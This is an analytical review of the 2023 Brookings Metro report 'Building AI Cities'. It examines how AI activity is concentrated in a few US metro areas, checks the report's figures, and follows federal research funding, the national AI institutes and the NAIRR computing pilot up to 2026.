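# Building AI Cities: the 2023 Brookings Metro report on spreading AI research and industry across the United States

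## What the report found and what it asked for

*Building AI cities*, by Mark Muro, Julian Jacobs and Sifan Liu, is a policy report on the geography of artificial intelligence in the United States. Brookings Metro, the part of the Brookings Institution that studies cities and regional economies, published it on July 20, 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. The authors argue that AI research, companies and jobs cluster in a few mostly coastal metro areas (cities plus the surrounding counties whose residents commute to them). They doubt that markets alone will change this, and they want governments to build up AI activity in more places. Their advice is first for Congress and the federal agencies, then for the states, universities and regional business groups that would have to carry out the plans.

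Muro is a senior fellow at Brookings, where Liu was a senior research analyst; Brookings lists Jacobs as a doctoral student at Oxford. Donors to the report and the program's related work include Microsoft, several foundations and the Central Indiana Corporate Partnership, a group led by chief executives in the Indianapolis region. The Partnership also runs AnalytiXIN, a data science initiative that Muro and colleagues hold up as an example for other regions. The acknowledgments list the Partnership as a donor, but the passages praising AnalytiXIN do not mention the donation. Brookings states that its publications represent their authors' views alone. The donation has no obvious bearing on the measurements of concentration, which rest on outside data, but it is a reason to treat the Indianapolis example with some caution, especially since the report mostly describes AnalytiXIN's plans.

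### How Brookings measured concentration

Most of the evidence comes from an earlier study, *The geography of AI* (Muro and Liu, 2021), which compared 384 metro areas on seven measures. Four concern research: federal grants to universities for AI projects, federal AI contracts with private firms, papers at two selective AI conferences, and patents. The other three concern business: companies that provide AI products, job postings for people with AI skills, and online résumés that list those skills.

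Muro and Liu divided each count by population, then used k-means cluster analysis to sort the metro areas into groups with similar scores. The method treats each metro area as a point whose coordinates are its scores on the measures. The analyst picks the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k provisional centers among the points and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centers.

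Muro and Liu had to choose the number of groups, k, because the algorithm does not set it. They tried values from 3 to 9, treated the research and business measures separately, and chose the grouping they found most useful. The tiers therefore depend partly on judgment, and a metro area near the boundary between two tiers might have been placed differently under another k.

| Tier in 2021 | Metro areas | Members |
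|---|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 | San Francisco, San Jose |
| Early adopters | 13 | New York, Boston, Seattle, Austin, Boulder, Santa Fe and others |
| Federal research and contracting centers | 21 | Pittsburgh, Ann Arbor, Madison, Ithaca and others |
| Potential adoption centers | 87 | Chicago, Atlanta, Dallas, Houston and others |
| Others | 261 | Places with no significant AI activity |

The two Bay Area metro areas had about a quarter of the country's AI conference papers, patents and companies. Per resident, they had about four times as many AI companies, job postings and résumés as the average early adopter. The 2023 report repeats this fourfold gap but omits "per capita," so the gap reads like a comparison of totals. Together with the 13 early adopters, the two Bay Area metros held about two-thirds of the nation's AI assets, while the bottom 261 places shared about 5%. Counting per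 resident also explains why Santa Fe is two tiers above Chicago.

The two-thirds figure for the top 15 metro areas does not hold for every measure. By Muro and Liu's count, the 87 potential adoption centers had 36% of AI job postings and 37% of federal research grants. That leaves less than two-thirds of each for all the other metro areas combined, so the top 15 cannot have reached two-thirds on either measure. The figure is more accurate for papers, patents and companies than for jobs.

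The method also raised the counts for headquarters cities. Muro and Liu credited a patent to its owner's location instead of the inventor's, and a company's research paper to its head office. A paper that Google employees wrote in New York would have counted for San Jose.

*Building AI Cities* used job postings from Lightcast, a labor market data firm, to gauge activity in generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Over ten months, 47% of generative AI postings came from just six metro areas: the two in the Bay Area, plus Seattle, Los Angeles, Boston and New York. In May 2023, nearly 60% of the new postings came from the Bay Area or one of the 13 early adopters.

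Muro and colleagues present this as a single piece of evidence from a field too new to offer much data, which is about right. They date the Lightcast data from January to May 2023 but do not explain how those five months fit with a ten-month share. Some job postings never lead to a hire. Data from the first months of a boom is also weak evidence about where the jobs will settle, since new technologies usually start out clustered.

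### The case for stepping in

In 2021, Muro and Liu cautiously concluded from their numbers that most regions should assess where they stood and few should try to become the next superstar. Two years later, *Building AI Cities* shifted from that advice to arguing for public intervention.

That case begins with how digital industries grow. The first firms in a field draw skilled workers and investors to their city, who then draw more firms. Economists call this agglomeration. Platforms strengthen this effect because a service with many users attracts more. An early lead therefore tends to widen, a pattern Brookings calls "winner-take-most." AI may be an extreme case, since the most advanced research needs computing power and data that few people outside big companies and rich universities can get.

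As AI work clusters in a few hubs, other regions lose educated workers, including some who might have founded companies or brought AI into local industries. Inside the hubs, housing prices rise sharply. Muro and colleagues also see a risk to the country as a whole. If a small set of firms and universities in a few cities decides what to build, the range of inventions may narrow, and uses in farming, logistics or manufacturing may go unexplored. Because clustering leads to more clustering, they want governments to act before the pattern becomes harder to change.

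Much of this argument depends on the claim that concentration narrows the range of invention, which is also its least supported claim. *Building AI Cities* says only that concentration "may be" having this effect, and offers no measurement. A later Brookings commentary, *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development*, tries to supply examples. One is MineMind, an equipment maintenance system that Pittsburgh-based U.S. Steel developed with Google Cloud using knowledge from its Minnesota ore operations. But here a Silicon Valley company worked with an industrial customer elsewhere, which suggests, if anything, that local knowledge can enter AI products without the AI industry moving. The commentary also points to medical models trained largely on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York, which may serve other patients badly. That is a real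 problem, but gathering data from more hospitals would address it more directly than opening laboratories in more cities.

The 2023 report presents federal technology spending during the Space Race as a precedent for public action. Citing work by Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, it says the spending brought society a return above 20% and permanently changed where high-tech industry is located. This is decent support for public research spending but weaker support for spreading the money out, because a high return on research does not show that the same dollars would have earned less in an existing hub.

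### Two objections

Muro and colleagues name two opposing views. One is that clusters are good for innovation and that the present distribution of AI activity across the country may be close to the best one. The idea goes back to the economist Alfred Marshall in the 1890s, and the strongest modern evidence for it comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021). That paper found that the ten largest clusters held 69% of US inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. Muro and colleagues draw on its figures, quoting nearly identical numbers to show how uneven the distribution is.

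Building AI Cities leaves out the main result of Moretti's paper. Moretti followed 109,846 inventors and found that when one of them moved to a city with a large cluster in the same field, the number and quality of that inventor's patents rose considerably. Moretti concludes that clustering produces large gains in total American innovation.

If inventors do better work near many others in their field, scattering them would leave the country as a whole with fewer inventions, which is a serious difficulty for the report. A narrower case for intervention is still possible. A government might accept the loss for the sake of fairness between regions, or try to build a few new clusters big enough to produce the same benefits. The report's phrase "vibrant AI clusters" suggests the second option, but the hope expressed for "scores" of promising regions is hard to reconcile with it, because money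 spread over that many places is unlikely to create a large cluster in any of them.

The other view is that technologies spread without help. For this view, the report relies on *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021), which tracked 29 technologies through patents, job postings and companies' earnings calls. The team has since redone the work with 1,286 technologies in *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024). They identified the technologies by looking for phrases that were new to patents after 1970 and using Wikipedia to pick out those that describe technologies. They then searched job postings from 2010 to 2019 and found 51 million that mentioned at least one of them.

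Silicon Valley and the corridor from Boston to Washington produced 56% of the most economically important technologies, and technologies spread slowly. To measure concentration, the researchers took each urban area's share of the jobs tied to a technology and calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of those shares divided by their average. This measure fell by 18.5% in the first decade after a technology emerged. At that pace, full dispersal takes more than 50 years.

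The less desirable jobs also spread first. Kalyani and colleagues found that low-skill jobs, which mostly involved using a technology, spread much faster than high-skill ones. Research, development and production stayed near the places that pioneered the technology, and those places kept a disproportionate share of the high-skill jobs for about four decades. The version that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2025 has the same main findings.

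The 50-year figure extrapolates from ten years of job postings that end before the generative AI boom. AI might spread faster, given how cheaply a small business can now use it. Still, the study supports Brookings's case by undercutting the idea that research jobs will reach Louisville or Tulsa within a working lifetime if those cities just wait. It does not show that a federal program can speed up the process.

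### How concentrated AI is now

Two years after the report, Brookings published a larger survey, *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), which covers 387 metro areas. It sorts 195 of them into six tiers and treats the other 192, which are smaller, separately. It uses 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption (the use of AI by businesses). San Francisco and San Jose again form a category of their own, with 13% of all AI job postings. The 28 "Star Hubs" rank below them. According to Work Shift, a news outlet that interviewed its authors, these 30 metro areas together have 67% of AI job postings.

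The shares the two studies reported for 2021 and 2025 don't show that AI has spread out dramatically, because they measure different things. The Bay Area had a quarter of AI papers, patents and companies in 2021, and 13% of AI job postings in 2025. The 2021 finding that 15 metro areas held two-thirds of AI was a rough summary of seven measures. The 2025 finding that 30 metro areas held 67% counted only job postings, and the earlier top 15 never had two-thirds of those.

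The tiers also changed. Dallas and Houston, both large metro areas, were potential adoption centers in 2021, two levels below Santa Fe, and are now Star Hubs. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report* gives 22,043 AI postings for its region in 2024, and InnovationMap's *Houston named ‘star’ metro for artificial intelligence in new report* gives 11,369 for Houston. Some of their rise may be real growth, but some surely comes from new measures, including venture capital deals, which the 2021 study did not count. Measuring a trend would require tracking one indicator over time for a fixed list of metro areas.

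In Brookings's view, AI has spread only modestly beyond the main centers. Muro was more upbeat in an interview for Route Fifty's *Usual cities dominate AI readiness, but more are rising* (2025). He called the industry "highly concentrated" but saw real progress around universities, particularly in the Sun Belt, and counted 40 or 50 places as "pretty formidable." He did not expect all of them to become superstars, but said that "we should act as if many can," a notably less cautious view than that of 2021.

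AI use is uneven too. Brookings' autumn 2025 follow-up, *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*, cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on the use of its chatbot Claude. People in Washington, D.C., used Claude 3.82 times as much as expected for the city's population, while use in Mississippi was far below the expected level.

Newer data are more limited. *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) reports an analysis by the property data firm VTS in which AI companies made up 46% of the demand for tech office space, with a quarter of it in one San Francisco district. Office demand is a good guide to where well-funded companies want to expand, but not to where most people who work with AI live.

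For *AI jobs crowd. Care jobs spread*, the job site MobiusEngine counted openings on October 29, 2026. It found half of AI roles in 16 cities, half of software engineer roles in 26, and half of registered nurse roles in 277. AI jobs therefore look only somewhat more clustered than other software work. The site could match only 65% of its AI listings to a city, and it counted cities instead of metro areas, which splits up the Bay Area. New York's lead over San Francisco in its ranking, 12.1% to 8.4%, therefore means little. Both sources suggest that AI remains heavily clustered in late 2026, but they don't show whether it is less clustered than in 2021.

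### Four aims and a division of labor

Muro and colleagues turn their case into four aims:

- **Research.** Put more public research money into institutions outside the hubs. They asked Congress for $8 billion in AI research funding in fiscal 2024 and for more of the AI institutes that the National Science Foundation (NSF) supports at universities.
- **Computing power and data.** Give researchers everywhere access to both, chiefly by building the National AI Research Resource, a shared national pool.
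- **Talent.** Train AI workers in more regions. Congress should fully fund the science scholarships, fellowships and traineeships in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. It should also make permanent the Good Jobs Challenge, a grant competition for regional job training.
- **Regional clusters.** Back groups of local firms, universities and governments with large competitive grants, through programs such as the Regional Tech Hubs and NSF's Regional Innovation Engines. Their model is a $65 million award for AI in Georgia's manufacturing industry.

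Much of what the report asked of Congress was money for programs it had already approved. An authorization sets the sum a program may receive, and an appropriation, usually part of a yearly budget law, provides the money it can spend. Congress can authorize billions and then appropriate a fraction of that, or nothing. *Building AI Cities* described the sums authorized for the Tech Hubs and the Engines as generous, but complained that the appropriations for fiscal 2023 fell far short of them.

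*Building AI Cities* gives Washington the larger role because only the federal government has the money and reach to counter clustering on a national scale. States and regions know their own industries and universities, so their job is to choose a specialty, bring local organizations together and run the programs. San Diego's economic development agency had published four studies of AI in local industries since 2020, and agencies in Ohio, Maryland, Michigan and New York had invested in promising young companies. In Indianapolis, AnalytiXIN set out to connect three Indiana universities with local employers and build a shared pool of health data. By late 2026, Brookings' *How new governors and legislators can ready their states* was urging states to concentrate on workforce skills, adoption by industry and physical infrastructure.

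*Building AI Cities* calls the state and local work "self-help," but much of what it recommends is preparing bids for federal grants. It argues that even a losing bid is worthwhile if it rallies a region behind a plan. Local philanthropy can cover part of the cost, as the Lilly Endowment has in Indiana. Few regions have a donor that large, and for the rest the plan depends heavily on what Congress appropriates.

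## Federal research funding and the national AI institutes

In *Building AI Cities*, Muro and colleagues requested $8 billion for nondefense AI research in fiscal 2024, the largest sum the report asked for. That fiscal year began ten weeks after the report came out.

### Where the $8 billion came from

*Building AI Cities* cites federal spending targets of $4 billion for 2023 and $8 billion for 2024. They come from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent body that Congress created to review the country's investment needs. In 2021 the commission advised Congress to double nondefense AI research spending every year, from $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Doubling every year over that period would give $64 billion, but NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* has no increase for fiscal 2021, which was already under way when the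 commission reported. The table starts at $2 billion for fiscal 2022 and doubles each year to reach $32 billion in fiscal 2026, so the report's targets for 2023 and 2024 are correct.

NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the plan behind the schedule, warned that companies were drawing professors and graduate students out of universities and that the supply of trained Americans was falling behind demand. Those concerns support a steep rise in funding but not any particular amount, and the commission called its figures initial estimates. For comparison, NSF's entire budget for fiscal 2026 is $8.75 billion, according to AIMBE (2026), a medical and biological engineering institute.

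The schedule set a national total but did not specify where the money should go. More funding would still have reached many places outside the hubs without new rules, because potential adoption centers such as Chicago and Atlanta already received more than a third of federal AI research grants.

### What the government has spent

NITRD, the program that coordinates computing research across federal agencies, publishes the official count of federal spending on AI research. It divides this into "core" spending, on projects mainly about AI, and "crosscut" spending, the AI portion of other work such as robotics or managing large data sets. In fiscal 2023, core spending was $1.91 billion and the total was $3.12 billion.

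NITRD calls these totals nondefense on its website, but its tables include the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Subtracting the Defense Department and DARPA leaves $2.47 billion, of which $1.34 billion is core.

The later rows below come from the same subtraction, using figures from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the White House's most recent tables.

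| Fiscal year | Commission's target | All agencies | Without defense | Without defense, core only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, actual | $4 billion | $3.12 billion | $2.47 billion | $1.34 billion |
| 2024, actual | $8 billion | $3.91 billion | $3.11 billion | $1.56 billion |
| 2025, estimated | $16 billion | $4.19 billion | $3.34 billion | $1.60 billion |
| 2026, requested | $32 billion | $2.82 billion | $2.19 billion | $1.25 billion |

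Two details in how the table counts funding make little difference to the overall pattern. The 2023 row omits $85 million in supplemental funds, while the 2024 and 2025 rows include theirs. The nondefense columns include the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, which spent $34 million on AI in 2023.

Muro and colleagues complained that 2023 spending fell "far short" of $4 billion. It reached between a third and 78% of that target, depending on how strictly the spending is counted. The commission was writing about nondefense research, so the fairest figure is probably $2.47 billion, or 62% of the target. The choice of count matters less for 2024, when spending was under half of what Muro and colleagues had asked for even with the Pentagon included. Nondefense agencies spent $3.11 billion that year on the broad count, or 39% of the amount requested.

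The totals are also less certain than they look. NITRD first listed $2.98 billion as the amount enacted for all agencies in 2024, but the council's later table lists $3.91 billion as the actual figure. NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department account for about 70% of the difference. Agencies decide what fraction of a broader project counts as AI, so some of the growth could be relabeling.

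*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, mislabels roughly $3.3 billion as nondefense AI investment in fiscal 2025. That number matches the administration's request for all agencies, including the Pentagon; the nondefense part was $2.64 billion. The council's newer estimate for nondefense agencies alone is $3.34 billion, so the commentary's figure turned out to be nearly right by coincidence.

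The drop in 2026 is a proposal, and the council notes that agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority fields. The Trump administration asked for a third less than the 2025 estimate, with cuts of 46% to crosscut spending and 22% to core projects. NSF's AI spending would have fallen from $890 million to $517 million. Congress largely rejected the administration's science cuts that year and kept funding for many agencies roughly level, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). The council's tables contain no final AI total for 2026 and no figures for 2027.

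In April 2026 the administration proposed similar reductions for fiscal 2027. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) lists NSF among the main targets, with a 54% cut that would leave the agency about $4 billion for all fields. NSF has been making fewer awards even with a level budget. It made 8,377 in fiscal 2025, down 21% by AIMBE's count, and as of April 2026 APS News found that it was making them even more slowly.

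Even the full $8 billion would have been too little to reshape the industry by volume alone, since CSIS puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024. CSIS argues for public research because companies underfund early work that mostly benefits others. That is a sound argument for federal grants in general, but those benefits can go to a firm anywhere, including San Francisco, so a regional policy needs some way to keep part of them near the research.

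### How the institutes are supposed to spread AI

Muro and colleagues looked to the National AI Research Institutes to help spread AI research across the United States. Each institute is a research program led by one university, with partners from other universities, industry and government. It focuses on a single field, such as climate-smart agriculture or AI in education, and receives $4 million to $5 million a year for four or five years. NSF runs the overall program and shares the cost with other agencies, including the Agriculture Department, which contributed $40 million in 2023.

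The choice of fields is central to the idea because Muro and colleagues expected some of the best new uses of AI to come from industries that regions already had, such as farming, transportation or logistics. An institute would develop tools for those industries and train people who understood them. A related NSF program, ExpandAI, would help minority-serving institutions build up their own AI research and teaching, partly through partnerships with the institutes. The commission had similarly argued in 2021 that more institutes would help the field grow beyond leading private universities and technology hubs.

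The weak point is that people can leave the region after their training. A doctoral student in Illinois can finish a federally funded degree and take a job in San Francisco. Muro and colleagues set out to reverse this brain drain. An institute can slow it only if local employers want its graduates, or if some graduates start companies and stay.

Some states have tried a version of this themselves. The Alabama Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence in Auburn brings together eight colleges and universities, three cities and a data center called AUBix. Muro and colleagues present it as an example of a local research consortium, though they cite no results from it.

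### From 19 institutes to 29

The 2023 report counted 19 institutes with links to 37 states, which must include the states of partners as well as lead universities. The network had grown to 29 institutes by July 2025, and AAU (2026), an association of research universities, gave the same number in February 2026. Muro and colleagues wrote that NSF was on track to launch seven more institutes in 2023, so most of the growth was already planned when they called for expansion.

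The July 2025 round shows the program's shift toward renewing existing institutes. NSF announced $100 million, with help from Capital One and Intel, for five institutes and a hub at the University of California, Davis, that connects the network. Three of the five, at Austin, Boulder and Urbana-Champaign, were renewals of institutes dating from 2020. The other two, at Cornell for new materials and at Brown for AI assistants, were new.

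None of the five is in the Bay Area, which counts in the program's favor. But Austin and Boulder were already early adopters in Brookings's 2021 ranking, and Ithaca, where Cornell is located, was among the federal research and contracting centers. NSF picks the lead universities by competition, so they tend to be strong research institutions already. Less prominent places can mostly benefit only as partners, and a partner's share of a $4 million annual budget may pay for only a few researchers.

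Muro and colleagues thought the institutes and related efforts, then receiving about $500 million over five years, could reasonably double in size in the next five, which would mean about $200 million a year. NITRD lists $118.5 million for the institutes in 2023, $69 million enacted for 2024 and $72.3 million requested for 2025. These figures exclude ExpandAI and vary with the timing of awards, so the drop in 2024 does not mean that existing institutes lost 40% of their funding. Most of the drop came from the Agriculture Department, whose contribution fell from $40 million to $8 million. Still, all three annual figures are well below $200 million.

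The number of institutes has fared better than funding, rising by about half in two years. To double the number to 38 by mid-2028, NSF would have to create nine more in the three years after the 2025 round, in which it created two. The proposed budget cuts make that unlikely. The commission wanted Congress to spend $600 million to add 30 institutes to the 15 that NSF had opened or planned by 2021, for a total of 45. The May 2026 White House supplement lists the institutes among its important investments but omits the table of their budgets that the previous edition included, so later spending is harder to track.

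There is little evidence that the institutes have produced local companies or jobs. In its 2025 announcement, NSF instead reported that more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators had benefited from the Boulder institute's classroom AI tools and lessons, and that the Illinois institute had worked on speeding up the discovery of new molecules. NSF's best commercial example was the Austin institute's research on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. NSF said this work is a key technology behind major Google products.

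This is a clear success for a research agency, but it fits Brookings's argument poorly, since Google is based in the Bay Area and the announcement gives no figures for companies founded or workers hired around Austin. Researchers could test the argument by tracking each institute's graduates and spinoffs for several years, then comparing its metro area with those of universities that narrowly lost the same competition. The renewed institutes have existed since 2020, so this work could begin now.

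### The Space Race as a precedent

Muro and colleagues relied on work about the Space Race by the economists Kantor and Whalley as proof that research money can change a region's economy. They cite a return above 20% from that work, which means that every $100 spent gave society more than $20 a year in benefits.

Measuring the effects of that spending is hard because NASA did not hand out contracts at random. If it chose places that were about to grow anyway, the contracts would appear to have caused that growth. Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA documents to help identify which industries in which counties had specialized in space-related technology before the race began, as the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) explains. Those places received a windfall because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, which had little to do with their own economic prospects.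 The study combines this with data on spending by NASA contractors and follows growth from 1947 to 1992.

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, found that the contractors' research raised output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing. Some workers moved to the places that received the money, but too few to make the local effects differ from the national ones. This weakens a common objection to place-based policy, that it only moves growth from one region to another.

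However, Kantor and Whalley conclude that the moonshot program had "only modest economic effects" on space-related industries, both locally and nationally. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, reports that the pair found limited evidence of widespread growth across the country, and quotes Kantor calling the economic outcomes "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume."

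The working paper that Kantor and Whalley (2023) released in July 2023, the same month as *Building AI Cities*, already had the word "modest" in its abstract, so this was not a late reversal. Muro and colleagues may have relied on an earlier draft. A high social return and modest growth in the space industries can both be true, because research can benefit people far from the factories that carried it out. But that kind of benefit does little for a policy meant to build up particular places. The study now supports a weaker claim than the report's, that public research money can modestly enlarge an industry where it is spent.

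Even that claim may not apply to the AI institutes. NASA's contractors built hardware for a single customer with an enormous budget, while an institute has a few million dollars a year for research and teaching. The counties in the study had also specialized in relevant technology before the money came, so their experience is a better guide to what federal funding might do for Pittsburgh or Ann Arbor, which already have strong AI research, than for the 261 metro areas where Brookings found no significant AI activity.

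## Access to computing power and data

A research grant is of limited use in AI if the researcher has no computers to run experiments on. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. This is done on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and the largest models need thousands of them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing (renting machines over the internet). Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from a university.

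The shortage affects which questions academics can study. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) describes them as underrepresented in the subfields that need the most compute, and in training and testing large models. Some professors get around this by working part-time for a company. That gives them access to chips, private data and unreleased models, but they are often not allowed to publish what they learn, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop. These jobs are presumably easier to find in San Jose than in Mississippi, so the workaround favors existing hubs.

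Data is a separate obstacle. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that researchers who answered an early NSF survey about their difficulties complained that some fields lack large data sets and that cleaning the available data takes a lot of work. Sensitive records are also subject to privacy rules, which apply no matter how much computing power researchers have.

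### The $2.6 billion plan

Muro and colleagues wanted the federal government to build the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing time, data, software and technical help. They asked for a "special mission" to lower barriers for researchers the field had left out because of race or location. A federal task force designed the NAIRR, and the Biden administration announced the task force's final report in *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (White House, 2023).

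The task force wanted Congress to appropriate $2.6 billion over NAIRR's first six years, according to MeriTalk's *AI Task Force Asks Congress for $2.6B to Stand Up R&D Hub*. The budget, which the supercomputing news site HPCwire quotes, set aside $2.25 billion of this for "resource providers," the organizations that would supply the computing and data. The government would invest $750 million every two years in new resources that would last six years, so that researchers always had some recent equipment.

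Muro and colleagues called the total "quite modest." It comes to about $433 million a year, or roughly 18% of what nondefense agencies spent on AI research in 2023.

NSF began in January 2024 with a much smaller two-year pilot that relied on existing government supercomputers and contributions from companies such as NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute*, a 2024 analysis from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, added up the speeds of the pilot's first six computing systems and estimated that together they matched about 5,000 H100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chip at the time. Meta alone planned to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

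Even the 5,000 figure overstates the pilot's capacity, because many of the systems were already busy with other science. CSET therefore multiplied each system's speed by the hours that AI projects could use it, which gave a total of 3.2 septillion operations (32 followed by 23 zeros). All the projects together had the equivalent of about ten days on the six systems at full speed. That would have been enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, once, but not enough to train GPT-4. CSET left out some hours that NSF had not yet assigned to a system, along with anything that joined after April 2024. But Summit, the supercomputer that supplied 87.5% of the capacity, was due to shut down that October.

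Few university researchers need to train a chatbot from scratch, however, and the pilot has supported useful work on a smaller scale. The AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture used the pilot's computers to train a model that identifies crop pests, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the pilot to show that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into hiding malicious code in their output. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* recommends using public compute for such safety and security research, which companies may neglect. The pest model fits the hope in *Building AI Cities* that new uses of AI would grow out of industries such as farming.

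### Who has used the pilot

The pilot has expanded quickly. Antypas counted 350 approved projects in 42 states in April 2025, and by early 2026 NSF had supported more than 600 research teams in all 50 states. In September 2026 NSF reported over 800 research projects. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's count of about 900 also includes educators.

Reaching all 50 states is a weak test of the geographic aim, because a state counts even if it has only one small project. ACCESS, an NSF program that allocates time on research computers, has also reached all 50 states, serving more than 2,000 institutions. Yet Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the category with the most research activity, made up about 71% of the users of such national systems and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

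Those figures predate NAIRR, and they show a divide between types of university more than between regions. But Allen and Taufer found a regional divide among R1 universities as well. Median spending on computing research was $6.1 million at those in states that qualify for EPSCoR, a federal program for places that win little research money, and $14.9 million at those elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that the pilot has helped many researchers who were already doing well. Stanford, in one of the two superstar metro areas, won computing time in the first round, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted National AI Research Resource Pilot*. Antypas notes that the pilot's researchers had funding from 11 federal agencies, foundations, and nonprofits. A professor who has never won a grant may have a harder time getting access. Some researchers never apply. The NSF workshop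 found that many AI researchers did not know what national resources existed, and that others were uncomfortable competing for them.

A better test would compare each metro area's share of the computing hours with its share of AI researchers. This looks feasible, since CSET took its hours from the pilot's public list of projects. The pilot would be spreading access if Bay Area universities had a smaller share of the hours than of the researchers, and adding to their lead if they had a larger one, regardless of how many states it reached.

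The official goals also no longer include the mission that Muro and colleagues wanted. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for a team to run the permanent version, lists four goals: faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, more use of public and private resources, and progress on making AI secure and understandable. The call mentions barriers to access, but none of the goals concerns where the users are.

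### What $35 million buys

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making NAIRR permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. The money pays for coordination. According to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), the two centers will build a single website for finding and requesting resources, train and support users, and work with the agencies and companies that supply the computers.

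The operations center's $35 million is almost 99% less than the task force's $2.6 billion, but most of the task force's budget was for the computers that researchers use, which NSF's rules bar the center from buying or running. Without the $2.25 billion for resource providers, the task force's plan comes to about $350 million over six years, or $58 million a year, compared with $7 million a year for the center. The center still looks small by this fairer comparison, although its budget does not have to cover the separately funded teams that run parts of the pilot.

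The federal government is also paying for some machines through other budgets. The largest is a computing facility led by the Texas center, which according to Antypas has total funding of about $457 million and will open in fiscal 2027. The center's director expects NAIRR's users to rely on the facility, but it will serve many sciences, so only part of its capacity will go to AI. NSF's announcement of the operations center includes nothing close to a new $750 million purchase every two years.

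A Senate bill, S. 4441, would establish NAIRR in law, which could protect it from a change of priorities at NSF. The computers and data would still come as contributions from agencies, states and private organizations, according to a summary on Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation. NAIRR's capacity can therefore vary with how much companies contribute, and they may contribute less when they need the chips themselves.

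### Florida's computers and Indiana's data

*Building AI Cities* does not assume that states and regions will wait for NAIRR. Its main local example is the University of Florida, which obtained powerful AI computers through a $70 million partnership with NVIDIA and Chris Malachowsky, a graduate who co-founded the company. Muro and colleagues say that Malachowsky's gift provided critical computing power, but they do not break down the $70 million. The breakdown matters to anyone who wants to copy the deal, because NVIDIA can give away its own chips for much less than another donor would have to pay for them.

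The university's provost wanted AI in every department, so that students in any subject would become familiar with it. A teaching institute supported by NVIDIA developed a curriculum for students and for local residents who wanted to prepare for AI's effects on their jobs. The effort also extended to schoolchildren, other Florida colleges and businesses.

This was a sensible way to use a large gift, since a supercomputer that only a few specialists can operate does little for the surrounding region. But it is weak evidence of regional development. *Building AI Cities* gives no figures for companies founded, workers hired or graduates who stayed in the area, and Florida's graduates can leave as easily as those of the AI institutes.

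Muro and colleagues admit that such deals depend on "fortuitous relationships." This one involved a graduate who had founded a leading chip company, and very few universities have one. Other universities can still ask a wealthy graduate in any industry for computers instead of a building, or offer a chip company thousands of students who will learn on its products. But universities with rich graduates and good corporate connections are often well supplied already, so a policy that relied on philanthropy would probably widen the gap between institutions.

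*Building AI Cities* gives an example from Indiana, where AnalytiXIN set out to link the medical and genetic records of consenting patients on a platform shared by the drug company Eli Lilly, the Indiana University Health hospitals, the university medical school's biobank and the state's health information exchange. The Indianapolis business group behind AnalytiXIN also helped fund the report. The platform was still in development in July 2023, and the report does not give the number of patients covered or any findings.

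Indiana's idea would be easier to copy elsewhere than Florida's, because every region has hospitals and patients. A medical data set from the Midwest would also help correct the coastal bias in the data used to build many medical models. But it is difficult to persuade hospitals to share records, obtain consent and put records from different systems into one format. Indiana also had a large drug company with an obvious use for the results, which most places lack. Even good data might not create local jobs, because a company in Boston could license the records and do all the analysis there.

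### Regional hubs without federal machines

On July 31, 2026, NSF opened a national program to support regional computing. Under *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), groups of universities and colleges can apply for five-year awards of $4 million to $12 million, ideally with state governments, companies and donors as partners. NSF expects to make about ten awards from roughly $100 million, with no more than one for each state or multistate region. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, and NSF plans a new deadline every November.

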